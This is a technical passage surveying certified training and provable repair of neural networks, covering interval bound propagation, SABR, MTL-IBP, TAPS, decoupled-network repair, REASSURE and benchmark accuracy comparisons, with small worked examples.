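Despite its name, certified training doesn't automatically give the finished network a certificate. The loss is a penalty, and the procedure stops after a fixed number of passes through the data, however large the penalty still is. Tao and Thakur therefore classify certified training as a form of regularised training and note that it doesn't guarantee the constraint. In the small example the loss reached zero, so the last set of bounds was also a proof. With 50,000 training images, the procedure minimises an average, so it can leave a large loss on one image if that slightly lowers the loss on many others.

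The loss for an image can still prove that no change within ε alters its label. If ℓ_cert is below log 2 ≈ 0.69, the terms e^(−mᵢ) add up to less than 1, so every mᵢ is positive. But the next training step changes the parameters, which invalidates the proof. The standard networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer by their mean and spread. De Palma computes the bounds during training with the statistics of the current batch of images, while the finished network uses stored averages, so the bounds in the loss describe a slightly different function from the one people later use.

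A verifier produces the certificates after training, on images the network has not seen. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. De Palma first tries interval and linear bounds, then an attack, and then branch and bound for up to 600 seconds per image.

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. The results collected by Kaulen and colleagues include a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classifies 80.11% of unchanged test images (its standard accuracy). At a radius of 2/255, linear bound propagation certifies 51.35% of the test images for this network, and branch and bound certifies 63.24%. Neither percentage guarantees anything about a new image. Certifying one requires running the verifier on it, and De Palma concedes that branch and bound is too slow to do this in real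 time.

Certified training normally starts from random weights, but the definition doesn't require this, and the loss can be applied to a network that has already been trained. An untrained network can have enormous interval bounds, so recent methods draw the initial weights from a narrow distribution that keeps the bounds small. De Palma then trains for one pass on ordinary images. In the 2/255 experiments, the radius grows slowly from zero to its final value over half of the 160 passes. Deshmukh and colleagues also started from random weights, because they wanted to isolate the effect of the training method and expected that fine-tuning an existing network might give different certification rates.

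### SABR, MTL-IBP and TAPS: giving up a sound loss

Since a verifier checks the network afterwards, the loss doesn't have to be a valid upper bound. An error in the loss can produce a worse network but never a false certificate. The most successful methods since 2023 use this freedom to reduce the interval loss in different ways.

SABR first uses an attack to find a damaging input within the full region, then computes interval bounds over only a small box around that input, shifted if necessary to stay inside the region. On the original small network, an attack on the lower limit can return x = 1, where the output is −1. A box with a fifth of the full width is [0.9, 1.1]. There ReLU(x) lies in [0.9, 1.1] and ReLU(x − 1) in [0, 0.1], so the interval bounds on the output are [−1.1, −0.8]. They extend 0.3 beyond the permitted band, which is much closer to the true violation of 0.2 than the 1.1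 that the full region gives. The loss can be too low if the attack misses the worst part of the region.

MTL-IBP keeps the full region and takes a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α) · ℓ_adv + α · ℓ_cert.

The small network has an adversarial loss of 0.2 and an interval loss of 1.1, so α = 0.1 gives a combined loss of 0.29. A related method, CC-IBP, averages the score differences first and then applies the loss function. In all three methods, the loss changes continuously from pure adversarial training to pure interval training as one number goes from 0 to 1. De Palma and colleagues called losses with this property "expressive" in 2024 and argued that the property explains the good results more than any particular formula does.

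TAPS divides the network instead. It propagates interval bounds through the earlier layers to get a box of possible intermediate values, then uses an attack to search this box for the values that do the most damage in the remaining layers. The box is too large, which overestimates the worst-case loss, and the attack may miss the worst point in it, which underestimates the loss, so the two errors partly offset each other. TAPS also connects the gradients of the two parts, so training can adjust the early layers to shrink the box where the attack succeeds. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by giving the early layers a small box instead of the full input region.

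The settings that work best can put very little weight on the interval loss. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma uses α = 0.004 at a radius of 2/255 but α = 0.5 at 8/255. At the smaller radius, this small weight narrows the intervals enough for branch and bound to finish the proof. At the larger radius, the intervals start out wider and more nodes can switch state, so the interval loss needs more weight. Without the interval loss, the method is just adversarial training, whose network had a certified accuracy of 1.2% in the comparison at the start of this section.

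The gain over plain interval training is large at small radii. Among the results De Palma lists from the literature for 2/255, plain IBP reaches 68.06% standard and 56.18% certified accuracy, while SABR reaches 79.89% and 63.28%. The verifier certified the SABR network on more inputs even though SABR's training loss gives a weaker guarantee than IBP's.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

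An alternative to an unsound loss is to keep the loss sound and compute it with tighter bounds, but this has usually produced worse networks than training with plain intervals, the loosest relaxation. This happened even though a tighter relaxation, such as the triangle relaxation, would not have penalised the steeper of the two correct functions above. Jovanović and colleagues named this result the paradox of certified training in 2022. De Palma attributes it to loose bounds being relatively smooth and continuous as functions of the network's parameters. This matters because training depends on how the bound responds when the parameters change, while a verifier only needs a good bound for one fixed network.

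The small network illustrates the continuity problem. A common rule for the slope α in linear bound propagation sets α = 1 if the node's upper bound u is larger than −l, and α = 0 otherwise. Now vary the bias of the second hidden node slightly around its original value of −1:

| Bias of the second node | −1.01 | −0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of its sum z on [0.5, 1.5] | [−0.51, 0.49] | [−0.49, 0.51] |
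| Slope α chosen by the rule | 0 | 1 |
| Linear lower bound on the output | −1.5 | −0.99 |
| Interval lower bound on the output | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| True minimum of the output | −1.01 | −0.99 |

The true minimum moves by 0.02, but the linear bound jumps by 0.51. At a bias of −1.01, the gradient of the linear bound with respect to the bias is zero, so gradient descent has no information that a slightly larger step would greatly improve the bound. The interval bound is worse on the right-hand side of the table but never jumps. Searching for the best slope, as α,β-CROWN does, removes this particular jump but adds an optimisation to every training step.

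Smoothness is a separate difficulty. The upper edge of the triangle has slope u/(u − l), and both bounds depend on every earlier weight. When l and u are both close to zero, a tiny change in one of those weights can alter the slope considerably, so the gradient is a poor guide to the loss one step later. Interval bounds contain no such ratio, only sums, products and ReLUs. In support of this account, Balauca and colleagues (2025) found that smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise made training with tight relaxations workable. Other recent work that De Palma cites finds that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, so tight bounds could help if the optimisation problem can be solved.

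The paradox may also be weaker than the early experiments suggested. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the intermediate layers and tighter linear bounds for the final output, and its original form moves back to pure intervals during training. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned both methods thoroughly on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one CROWN-IBP network reached 76.33% standard and 60.94% certified accuracy, while a comparable IBP network reached 69.18% and 55.99%. Keeping more of the linear bound until the end of training helped. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP had to end almost entirely on intervals to reach good certified accuracy, and it had no clear advantage over IBP. This is consistent with an optimisation explanation, since a larger radius makes more nodes unstable and gives the linear bounds more places to jump, but the experiment did not test that directly.

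### Current accuracies, and how far to trust them

Certified training has no single best result, because every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues object that most papers report one hand-picked setting per method, so a comparison can depend more on the choice of setting than on the method. They looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which neither accuracy can be raised without lowering the other. For each method and benchmark, they ran an automatic search of 300 training trials. Fast incomplete verifiers ranked the candidates, and α,β-CROWN then checked selected networks from the front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

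De Palma tries to improve the trade-off itself with distillation, in which one network (the student) learns partly from another (the teacher). The teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. It is accurate and hard to attack, but almost impossible to verify. The student minimises the CC-IBP loss plus a term that measures how far the values in its last hidden layer can move from the teacher's when the image changes. This term combines an attack and interval bounds in the same proportion as the CC-IBP loss.

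The table gives selected results from both papers. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and larger images than CIFAR-10. The distillation results are averages over six training runs.

| Benchmark and radius | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 81.96% | 64.11% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% | 64.54% | Kaulen and colleagues |
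| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP with distillation | 81.59% | 64.43% | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP, retuned | 50.98% | 35.35% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR, retuned | 56.06% | 34.26% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP with distillation | 55.18% | 35.05% | De Palma |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR, retuned | 42.10% | 27.42% | Kaulen and colleagues |
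| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP with distillation | 43.86% | 27.61% | De Palma |

In De Palma's own comparison at 2/255, distillation raised standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. Teachers trained only on ordinary images produced worse students, so the teacher's robustness matters. But retuned SABR reaches almost the same accuracies without a teacher, so better settings might also have produced some of the gain. On TinyImageNet, the distilled network beats retuned SABR on both measures, while retuned MTL-IBP has certified accuracy three points higher and standard accuracy four points lower. The natural next experiment would be to combine distillation with the wider search, which nobody has done yet.

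Progress at the larger radius has been much slower. When retuned, plain IBP, a method from 2018, certifies about as many CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 as any newer method in the table. The newer methods mainly improve standard accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier papers overstated the advances because they compared new methods with poorly tuned old ones.

All these figures are somewhat too high. Both papers follow the field's habit of choosing settings by their results on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice clearly problematic and measure its effect on CIFAR-10. When they chose settings on a separate part of the training data, every method's front at 2/255 was strictly worse. They also treat differences of less than half a point as insignificant, since repeated training runs vary by about that much,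 and the three certified accuracies at 2/255 differ by less than that.

The loss in standard accuracy depends strongly on the radius. De Palma's adversarially trained teachers classify 88.23% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly at 2/255 and 78.16% at 8/255. Their certified students classify 81.55% and 55.13% correctly, a loss of about 7 and 23 points. Ordinary training, which ignores robustness, would usually give higher accuracy than the teachers have.

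Comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack shows how much a better verifier could help. At 2/255, the distilled networks withstand attacks on 70.62% of the images and are certified on 64.43%. A better verifier could settle the cases in between, about 6% of the images, where neither the attack nor the verifier succeeds. At 8/255, the figures are 36.40% and 35.05%, so even a perfect verifier would barely raise certified accuracy, and a larger gain would require a different network. Longer verification also brings diminishing returns. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the total time for SABR at 2/255 fell from 1,585 to 227 hours and the front stayed the same.

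Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.008, just above 2/255, they report verifying 58% of images with adversarial training and 0% with interval training. This is weak evidence against certified training because they used small networks of an unusual recursive design and trained the adversarial network at four times the radius of the interval network. They also report 94% verified accuracy for the adversarial network at a radius of 0.001, which is higher than the standard accuracy of De Palma's convolutional teachers and hard to explain for such a small model. Plain IBP certifies around 56% at 2/255 in the larger studies, so the failure of interval training here probably comes from this particular setup.

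ReLU networks may not be the best choice at large radii. SortNet, a network built so that its output can never change by more than its input does, certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, about five points more than any ReLU network in the table, with a standard accuracy of 54.84%. At 2/255 the order reverses, and SortNet certifies only 56.94%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at the larger radius that adjusting the training loss would not remove.

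## Provable repair: changing a network so that stated inputs come out right

Provable repair starts from a trained network that gives wrong answers on known inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur's first example is SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters. It correctly labels 93.6% of ordinary photographs from nine classes, but only 18.6% of 752 photographs from the same classes that modern classifiers commonly get wrong. It labels one fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence. The goal of repair is a corrected network that is guaranteed to label those photographs correctly and otherwise behaves as before.

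### Repair, minimal repair and minimal layer repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur define three terms for point and region specifications whose output conditions are linear inequalities:

- A *repair* of a network N is another network N′ that meets the specification.
- A *minimal repair* is a repair whose parameters θ′ lie as close as possible to the old parameters θ, in a measure of distance that the user chooses.
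- A *minimal layer repair* is the closest among the repairs that change only one given layer.

The first definition is very weak. If a specification requires outputs between −0.8 and −0.4 on some interval, a network that returns −0.6 for every input counts as a repair, even though it loses the original network's behavior everywhere else. Only the requirement that the change be minimal keeps the new network close to the original.

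Sotoudeh and Thakur set four aims for a repair method:

- *Efficacy*: the repaired network is correct on every input in the specification.
- *Generalisation*: it is also correct on similar inputs.
- *Locality*: it behaves like the old network on dissimilar inputs.
- *Efficiency*: the method runs fast enough to be useful.

Their method guarantees efficacy, and they prove a bound on its running time. It addresses locality only indirectly, on the assumption that a small change in the parameters means a small change in behaviour. It is not designed for generalisation, so how far a repair extends to similar inputs has to be measured by experiment.

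### Why not retrain?

One alternative is to add the faulty inputs to the training data and retrain, but Sotoudeh and Thakur object that this takes days or weeks for SqueezeNet. Retraining also needs the original data, which the owner may have lost, never had, or had to delete under privacy rules. And it can introduce new errors, because it can change any part of the network.

Fine-tuning avoids the first two problems by continuing gradient descent on only a small set of new examples. But the network can forget what it learned from the original data, and nothing keeps the change small. The result also depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate. A failed run doesn't show whether no good set of parameters exists or whether another learning rate would have found one.

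These objections are stronger for region specifications than for points. On the SqueezeNet images, fine-tuning reached full efficacy in every experiment, and Sotoudeh and Thakur object to its speed and to the loss of accuracy on other images. For a region, fine-tuning can only train on samples, and on a collision-avoidance network it failed even on those. The original network misclassified 3 of the sampled points, and the fine-tuned one misclassified 181.

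### Minimal modification as a verification problem

*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of looking for the smallest correcting change. A verifier normally searches for an input to a fixed network. The paper shows how to use an ordinary verifier to search for a modified network while the inputs stay fixed, provided that only one layer changes.

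The small network N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) shows how this works. Let δ₁ be the change in the incoming weight of the first node, δ₂ the change in the incoming weight of the second, and δ₃ the change in the second node's bias. At the fixed input x = 0.5, the output is

−ReLU(0.5 + 0.5δ₁) + ReLU(−0.5 + 0.5δ₂ + δ₃).

This is a small ReLU network whose inputs are the three changes. A verifier can therefore search for changes, within a given size limit, that bring the output into the permitted range. A binary search over that limit finds the smallest one that works, to within a small tolerance. With several faulty inputs, the verifier handles one copy of the network for each, and all copies share the same changes.

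Verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so these copies soon make verification slow. Repairing only the output layer avoids this problem. No ReLU follows that layer, so its output depends linearly on its own weights, and a linear program can find the smallest change. Output-layer repair is still used. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, includes a simple method that minimises the total size of the changes to the last layer's weights and biases.

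To repair a whole region of inputs, Goldberger and colleagues alternated between repair and verification. They corrected the known faulty points, used a verifier to find another violation, added it to the list and started again from the original network. On a collision-avoidance network, they stopped after several days, while the verifier was checking the third modification. The counterexamples it had found were far apart, which suggests that the violations were not confined to one small part of the region.

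### One weight, two effects

Sotoudeh and Thakur explain the difficulty by changing a single weight. If the incoming weight of the small network's second node changes from 1 to 2, the network computes −x + ReLU(2x − 1) for x ≥ 0. The slope to the right of the bend becomes 1 instead of 0, and the bend moves from x = 1 to x = 0.5 because the node now switches on earlier. At x = 0.75, where the node used to be off, the output rises from −0.75 to −0.25.

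They call this *coupling*: the same weights determine where the linear regions lie and which linear function the network computes inside each. For a fixed input, coupling can put a kink in the output as the weights change. In the formula for x = 0.5 above, increasing δ₂ alone has no effect until it reaches 1, after which each further unit adds 0.5 to the output. A solver has to allow for such a kink at every ReLU the change can affect, for every input in the specification. With 100 inputs and 300 ReLUs, that can mean 30,000 kinks.

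Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) note in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, citing Goldberger and colleagues, that the problem is NP-hard even if all activation functions are ReLUs and the repair changes only one layer. Region repair looks harder still, because it means deciding whether there are parameters for which all inputs satisfy the specification, whereas verification means deciding whether some input violates it. Wurm places a version of the problem, in which a limited number of parameters may change and each must take a value from a finite grid, in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe contains harder problems than NP does. This is only an upper bound on the difficulty, though Wurm conjectures that it is exact.

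### The decoupled network

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the difficulty by changing what kind of network the repair may produce. A *decoupled network* has two sets of weights, an activation channel and a value channel. It processes an input in two steps:

1. The activation channel runs as an ordinary network, and the computer records which ReLUs are active.
2. The value channel runs on the same input with its own weights. Each of its nodes passes its sum on if the matching node in the activation channel was active, and outputs zero otherwise. The sign of its own sum plays no part.

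The second step produces the output. If both channels have the original weights, the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. The repair then changes only the value channel.

If we set the same weight to 2 in the value channel only, the second node still switches on at x = 1, because the activation channel determines where it switches. The output is still −x left of 1, and right of 1 it is −x + (2x − 1) = x − 1. The linear regions have not moved, but the function now jumps from −1 to 0 at x = 1. An ordinary ReLU network cannot do this, because its output is always continuous.

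Two theorems make the construction useful. The first is that, for any fixed input, the output depends linearly on the weights of any one layer of the value channel. This holds because the activation channel fixes which nodes are on, so the input to the changed layer is constant and everything after it only multiplies by constants and adds. It fails if two layers change at once, because their unknown weights are multiplied together. The second theorem is that, in networks built from piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU, changing the value channel never moves a linear region.

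The method also works for smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, if the specification covers only points. The value node then uses the tangent line to the curve at the activation node's input. This line is generally a poor approximation of the curve away from that input, but it introduces no error here because the decoupled network's value channel is defined to use the line instead of the curve.

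### Point repair as a linear program

The small network must satisfy a point specification with two inputs: N(0.5) must lie between −1 and −0.8, and N(1.5) between −0.2 and 0. Currently N(0.5) is −0.5 and N(1.5) is −1, so both are outside their ranges. Suppose the repair is allowed to change the first layer.

The algorithm first computes how much each output changes per unit of change in each parameter. These numbers form a matrix called the Jacobian. For the changes δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ defined above, they are:

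| Input | Current output | Per unit of δ₁ | Per unit of δ₂ | Per unit of δ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Because the dependence is linear, these rows give the new outputs exactly, however large the changes are. The specification becomes

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5δ₁ ≤ −0.8,

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5δ₁ + 1.5δ₂ + δ₃ ≤ 0.

The first line requires δ₁ to be between 0.6 and 1. The smallest value, 0.6, lowers the output at 0.5 to −0.8, but also lowers the output at 1.5 by 0.9, to −1.9. The second node then has to add at least 1.7 at 1.5. Per unit of change, its weight adds 1.5 and its bias only 1, so the smallest sufficient change is δ₂ = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.133 and δ₃ = 0. The total change is about 1.733, and the repaired decoupled network gives −0.8 and −0.2, as required.

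"Smallest" here means the smallest sum of absolute changes, known as the ℓ₁ norm. Sotoudeh and Thakur minimise this sum with a linear program, which Goldberger and colleagues thought the absolute values ruled out. Sotoudeh and Thakur use the standard trick of giving each change δ an extra variable t, with t ≥ δ and t ≥ −δ, and minimising the sum of the t's. At the minimum, each t equals the absolute value of its δ.

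A user can instead minimise the largest single change, the ℓ∞ norm, which gives a different repair. For the small network, it is δ₁ = 0.6, δ₂ = 0.68 and δ₃ = 0.68. Minimising the ℓ₁ norm tends to change a few parameters a lot, while minimising the ℓ∞ norm tends to spread smaller changes over many. Goldberger and colleagues saw this when they looked for the smallest change to a digit classifier's output layer that would alter the classifier's answer to one chosen image. The ℓ₁ solution changed one of the layer's 1,500 weights, and the ℓ∞ solution changed almost all of them.

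### The same changes in the ordinary network

The guarantee belongs to the decoupled network. Putting the weights 1.6 and 2.133 into the ordinary network gives

−ReLU(1.6x) + ReLU(2.133x − 1).

At x = 1.5 this still equals −0.2. At x = 0.5, the second node receives 1.067 − 1 = 0.067, which is positive, so it switches on. The output is −0.8 + 0.067 ≈ −0.733, above the limit of −0.8, so the repair fails. The change in the second weight has passed 1, where the formula for x = 0.5 has its kink.

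| x | Original network | Repaired decoupled network | Same changes in the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.733 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −1.44 | −0.52 |
| 1.1 | −1 | −0.413 | −0.413 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

The table also shows that a minimal repair, which makes the smallest change to the parameters, can still change outputs substantially at inputs outside the specification. The decoupled network's output jumps from −1.6 to −0.467 at x = 1, where the original network was continuous, and at x = 2 it differs from the original output by more than 1.

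The ordinary network can be repaired in the same layer, but the change has to be a little larger. With δ₁ = 0.6, δ₂ = 1.2 and δ₃ = −0.1, the second node's sum at x = 0.5 is zero, the outputs are −0.8 and −0.2, and the total change is 1.9 instead of 1.733. To find this repair, a method must keep the second node off at 0.5 while it adjusts the weights. Methods that keep the architecture work in roughly this way.

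If only the output layer changes, the two kinds of network are equivalent. No activation function comes after that layer, so no node can switch, and the owner can put the new weights straight into the original network. If any other layer changes, the owner has to keep the decoupled network and run both channels, which takes some extra computation. Existing tools may also not accept a decoupled network. The method in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) returns a standard network, which other software can use directly, and the paper lists this as an advantage.

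### Repairing a region through its key points

The region specification for the small network requires −0.8 ≤ N(x) ≤ −0.4 for every x in [0.5, 1.5]. These are infinitely many conditions, but for a decoupled ReLU network it is enough to impose a few of them. The repair doesn't move the network's linear regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of x. A linear function maps a polytope to a polytope and corners to corners, so if the outputs at all corners of a region satisfy the linear inequalities, all other outputs in that region do too.

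The algorithm therefore cuts the input set along the borders of the linear regions and collects the corners of the pieces, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call *key points*. It then solves a point repair for the key points. Here the pieces are [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5], so the key points are 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

The point x = 1 needs two conditions, one for each piece. A repaired decoupled network can jump at the border, so the algorithm has to check the value that the output approaches from either side. The four conditions are:

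- at 0.5: −0.8 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5δ₁ ≤ −0.4;
- at 1, from the left: −0.8 ≤ −1 − δ₁ ≤ −0.4;
- at 1, from the right: −0.8 ≤ −1 − δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ ≤ −0.4;
- at 1.5: −0.8 ≤ −1 − 1.5δ₁ + 1.5δ₂ + δ₃ ≤ −0.4.

Sotoudeh and Thakur leave out δ₂ + δ₃ in the third condition, which doesn't affect the result here because both are zero. The first condition requires δ₁ ≥ −0.2 and the second requires δ₁ ≤ −0.2, so δ₁ must be −0.2. The other two conditions then hold without further change. The repaired function is −0.8·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). It falls from −0.4 at x = 0.5 to −0.8 at x = 1 and rises to −0.7 at x = 1.5, so its range is [−0.8, −0.4]. This repair also works in the ordinary network, because a first node with weight 0.8 still switches on at zero and the second node hasn't changed.

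The repair is correct, but interval bound propagation can't certify it. On [0.5, 1.5], the first node's output lies between 0.4 and 1.2 and the second's between 0 and 0.5. The interval bounds on the network's output are therefore [−1.2, 0.1], far wider than the permitted band. The triangle relaxation gives exactly [−0.8, −0.4]. Certified training would have pushed the network towards a flatter function until the intervals fitted. The repair doesn't do this, because its proof uses the exact linear regions rather than intervals.

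This solution leaves no room for rounding error because the output touches both limits. In 32-bit floating point, the nearest number to 0.8 is about 0.800000012. With that weight, the output at x = 1 falls just below −0.8 and violates the specification. According to Wurm, repair tools search over continuous weights and round afterwards, so this can happen to any repair that only just satisfies its conditions. Solving the linear program for a slightly narrower band is the natural precaution.

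### What the answer "no repair" means

With a narrower band, such as −0.79 to −0.41, the linear program for the small network has no solution, and the algorithm returns "no repair". On [0.5, 1], the repaired function is a straight line through the origin, so its output at 1 is always twice its output at 0.5. Only one such line fits the original band, and none fits a narrower one.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's theorem covers both point and region repair. It guarantees that, for a given layer, the algorithm either returns a network that meets the specification with the smallest possible change to that layer, or proves that no change to that layer of the decoupled network can meet it. Failed fine-tuning does not show whether a repair exists. When they used all 752 difficult photographs, the algorithm found a repair for seven of the ten SqueezeNet layers they tried, proved that no repair exists for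 two, and ran out of time on one. On a collision-avoidance network, only the last layer could be repaired.

The proof doesn't extend to the same layer of the ordinary network. In the small network, changing the second node's bias from −1 to −0.7 gives −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.7). This function falls to −0.7 at x = 0.7 and then stays level, so its range on [0.5, 1.5] is [−0.7, −0.5]. That range fits inside the narrower band with room to spare, and the total change is 0.3. The repair moves the bend from x = 1 to x = 0.7, which the decoupled network can't do because its activation channel keeps the bend at x = 1.

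The result for one layer also does not carry over to other layers or to changing several layers together. A user can run the algorithm on each layer in turn and compare the results, which is worthwhile because the damage to the network's behaviour on other inputs varies greatly between layers. To change several layers, Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest either solving a harder optimisation problem with quadratic constraints or repeating single-layer repairs.

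Refaeli and Katz searched for changes across several layers, using ordinary networks and point specifications. Their method splits the network in two, proposes new values for the layer where the halves meet, and has a solver find the smallest single-layer change in each half that produces them. In their hand-made example, the best change to one layer has size 2.21 and a change across two layers has size 2.11. The gain was even smaller on a trained digit classifier, where the largest weight change in 2,000 attempts to correct one image averaged 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with the last layer alone. The search is heuristic and may miss smaller two-layer changes. Still, these results give little reason to think that restricting repairs to one layer makes them much larger.

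### How large a region the method can handle

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that point repair takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. For region repair, the bound also depends on the number of key points, which can grow exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Theoretical results suggest that growth is typically slower, on the order of mⁿ regions for m nodes and an n-dimensional input set. That is manageable when the set is a line or a plane, but not when it has hundreds of dimensions, one for each pixel of an image.

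Their experiments therefore use thin slices of the input space. For a digit classifier, each slice is the straight line from a clear image to the same image in fog, and the repaired network must give the correct label at every fog density along it. A hundred lines produced 16,024 key points. For the collision-avoidance network, they chose ten two-dimensional slices through the five-dimensional box of inputs that the eighth ACAS Xu property covers. These produced more than 150,000 key points, and the whole repair took 21 seconds.

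The guarantee covers only those ten slices, which contain infinitely many inputs but take up none of the box's five-dimensional volume. Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested the repaired network on 5,466 inputs from other slices that the original network had got wrong. The repaired network got 5,176 of them right but still failed on 290.

The eighth property permits two advisories, and a linear program can't express "one or the other". For each key point, Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore chose whichever of the two had the lower score in the original network. This is safe only if all corners of a linear region get the same advisory. Suppose that at one corner the two permitted advisories score 0 and 10, at another they score 10 and 0, and a forbidden advisory scores 4 at both. The lowest score wins, so both corners are correct. But halfway between them, the permitted advisories both score 5, and the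 forbidden one wins with 4.

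## Repair over whole regions without changing the architecture

Key-point repair requires a list of all linear regions inside the input set and all their corners. Even a box within a single linear region has 2ⁿ corners in n dimensions, which is 32 for the five collision-avoidance inputs and about 10²³⁶ for a 784-pixel digit image. If the box crosses several linear regions, the boundaries between them add more corners. As Tao and colleagues point out, Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool therefore accepts only two-dimensional slices of the input space.

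Repairing slices can leave violations between them. Tao and colleagues took five foggy images of an "8" that a digit classifier got wrong and rotated each one to seven angles between −30 and 30 degrees. The specification required the label "8" for every weighted average of the seven versions of an image. Key-point repair couldn't handle these sets of averages, so the researchers gave it 3,187 linear regions sampled from flat triangles between the rotated images. The repair took over an hour and succeeded on all the sampled regions, but the network still violated the full specification.

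The other drawback is that the result is a decoupled network. Sotoudeh and Thakur left it to future work to convert such a network back into an ordinary one that still meets the specification.

### REASSURE: a patch for each linear region

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, keep all the old weights and add a small network for each faulty linear region. Their tool, REASSURE, treats a faulty region A as follows:

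1. It runs the network on a faulty input and records which ReLUs are active. This gives the linear inequalities that describe A.
2. A linear program finds a linear function p, the patch, such that N + p meets the specification on A. Among all such functions, it picks one whose largest absolute value on A is as small as possible.
3. REASSURE builds a support network g from ReLUs. It equals 1 on A and falls to 0 within a short distance outside.
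4. It adds h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K) to the network's output, where K is at least as large as |p| anywhere in the input domain.

h equals p where g = 1 and zero where g = 0. N + h is still a continuous ReLU network, but it has more nodes than N.

In a small example, the network N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) must output values between −0.8 and −0.4 on [0.5, 1.5]. On the piece [1, 1.5] it outputs −1, so the smallest patch adds a constant 0.2. If the support network falls to zero over a distance of 0.1, the repaired output is −0.8 from 1 to 1.5, −0.9 at 1.55 and −1 again from 1.6 onwards. Outputs below 0.9 also stay the same. The piece [0.5, 1] needs its own patch.

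Fu and Li prove that a patch leaves every linear region that doesn't touch A unchanged, and that a correct neighbour of A stays correct if g falls steeply enough. Changes to existing weights can't offer this kind of locality. Fu and Li tested REASSURE on a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs. It repaired all 87 faulty regions in about 2.5 seconds, and none of the 79 correct regions they checked became faulty.

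### The dispute over REASSURE's guarantees

Fu and Li call their method, REASSURE, sound and complete, and state that "a patch is guaranteed to be found for any buggy input". Tao and colleagues dispute both claims. They agree that REASSURE can always repair a single point, but give cases with several requirements where it fails.

One of their cases puts three points in the same linear region. A similar one for the small network is

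N(1.25) ≤ −1, N(1.5) ≥ −0.9, N(1.75) ≤ −1.

All three points lie in [1, 2]. REASSURE adds one linear function there, so the repaired network is still linear between 1.25 and 1.75. Its value at 1.5 is then the average of the values at the two ends, which can't exceed −1. Yet a repair exists, and it needs only the same two hidden nodes and an output bias:

−ReLU(0.8x − 1.2) + ReLU(0.4x − 0.5) − 1.

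Its outputs at the three points are −1, −0.9 and −1. According to Tao and colleagues, REASSURE doesn't detect such a conflict and returns an incorrect network instead of reporting failure. They describe similar failures when one linear region intersects two input sets with different requirements, and when two neighbouring regions have different requirements.

Whether these cases refute the theorems depends on which of Fu and Li's definitions one uses. They define a specification as a union of whole linear regions with a single convex set of permitted outputs, which excludes the counterexamples with conflicting requirements. But their definition of point repair gives each faulty input its own correct output, and their completeness theorem covers that problem too. The three-point case shows that the theorem is false as stated for point repair.

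The narrower definition also excludes ordinary specifications. The interval [0.5, 1.5] covers only part of each of the small network's linear regions [0, 1] and [1, 2], so it isn't a union of whole regions. Extending the requirement to all of [0, 1] would force the output at input 0 to drop from 0 to −0.4, which the original specification doesn't require.

A more practical objection is that patches can make a network much larger. Tao and colleagues calculate that each patch adds 164,851 parameters to a digit classifier that has 89,610. After 500 patches, another classifier grew from 150,210 parameters to 318 million, and evaluating one image took a minute and 8 GB of graphics memory. Fu and Li report that each region added only 66 parameters in their aircraft test, because they discard redundant inequalities and the network has only three inputs. Both figures are plausible, but the method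 is better suited to small networks.

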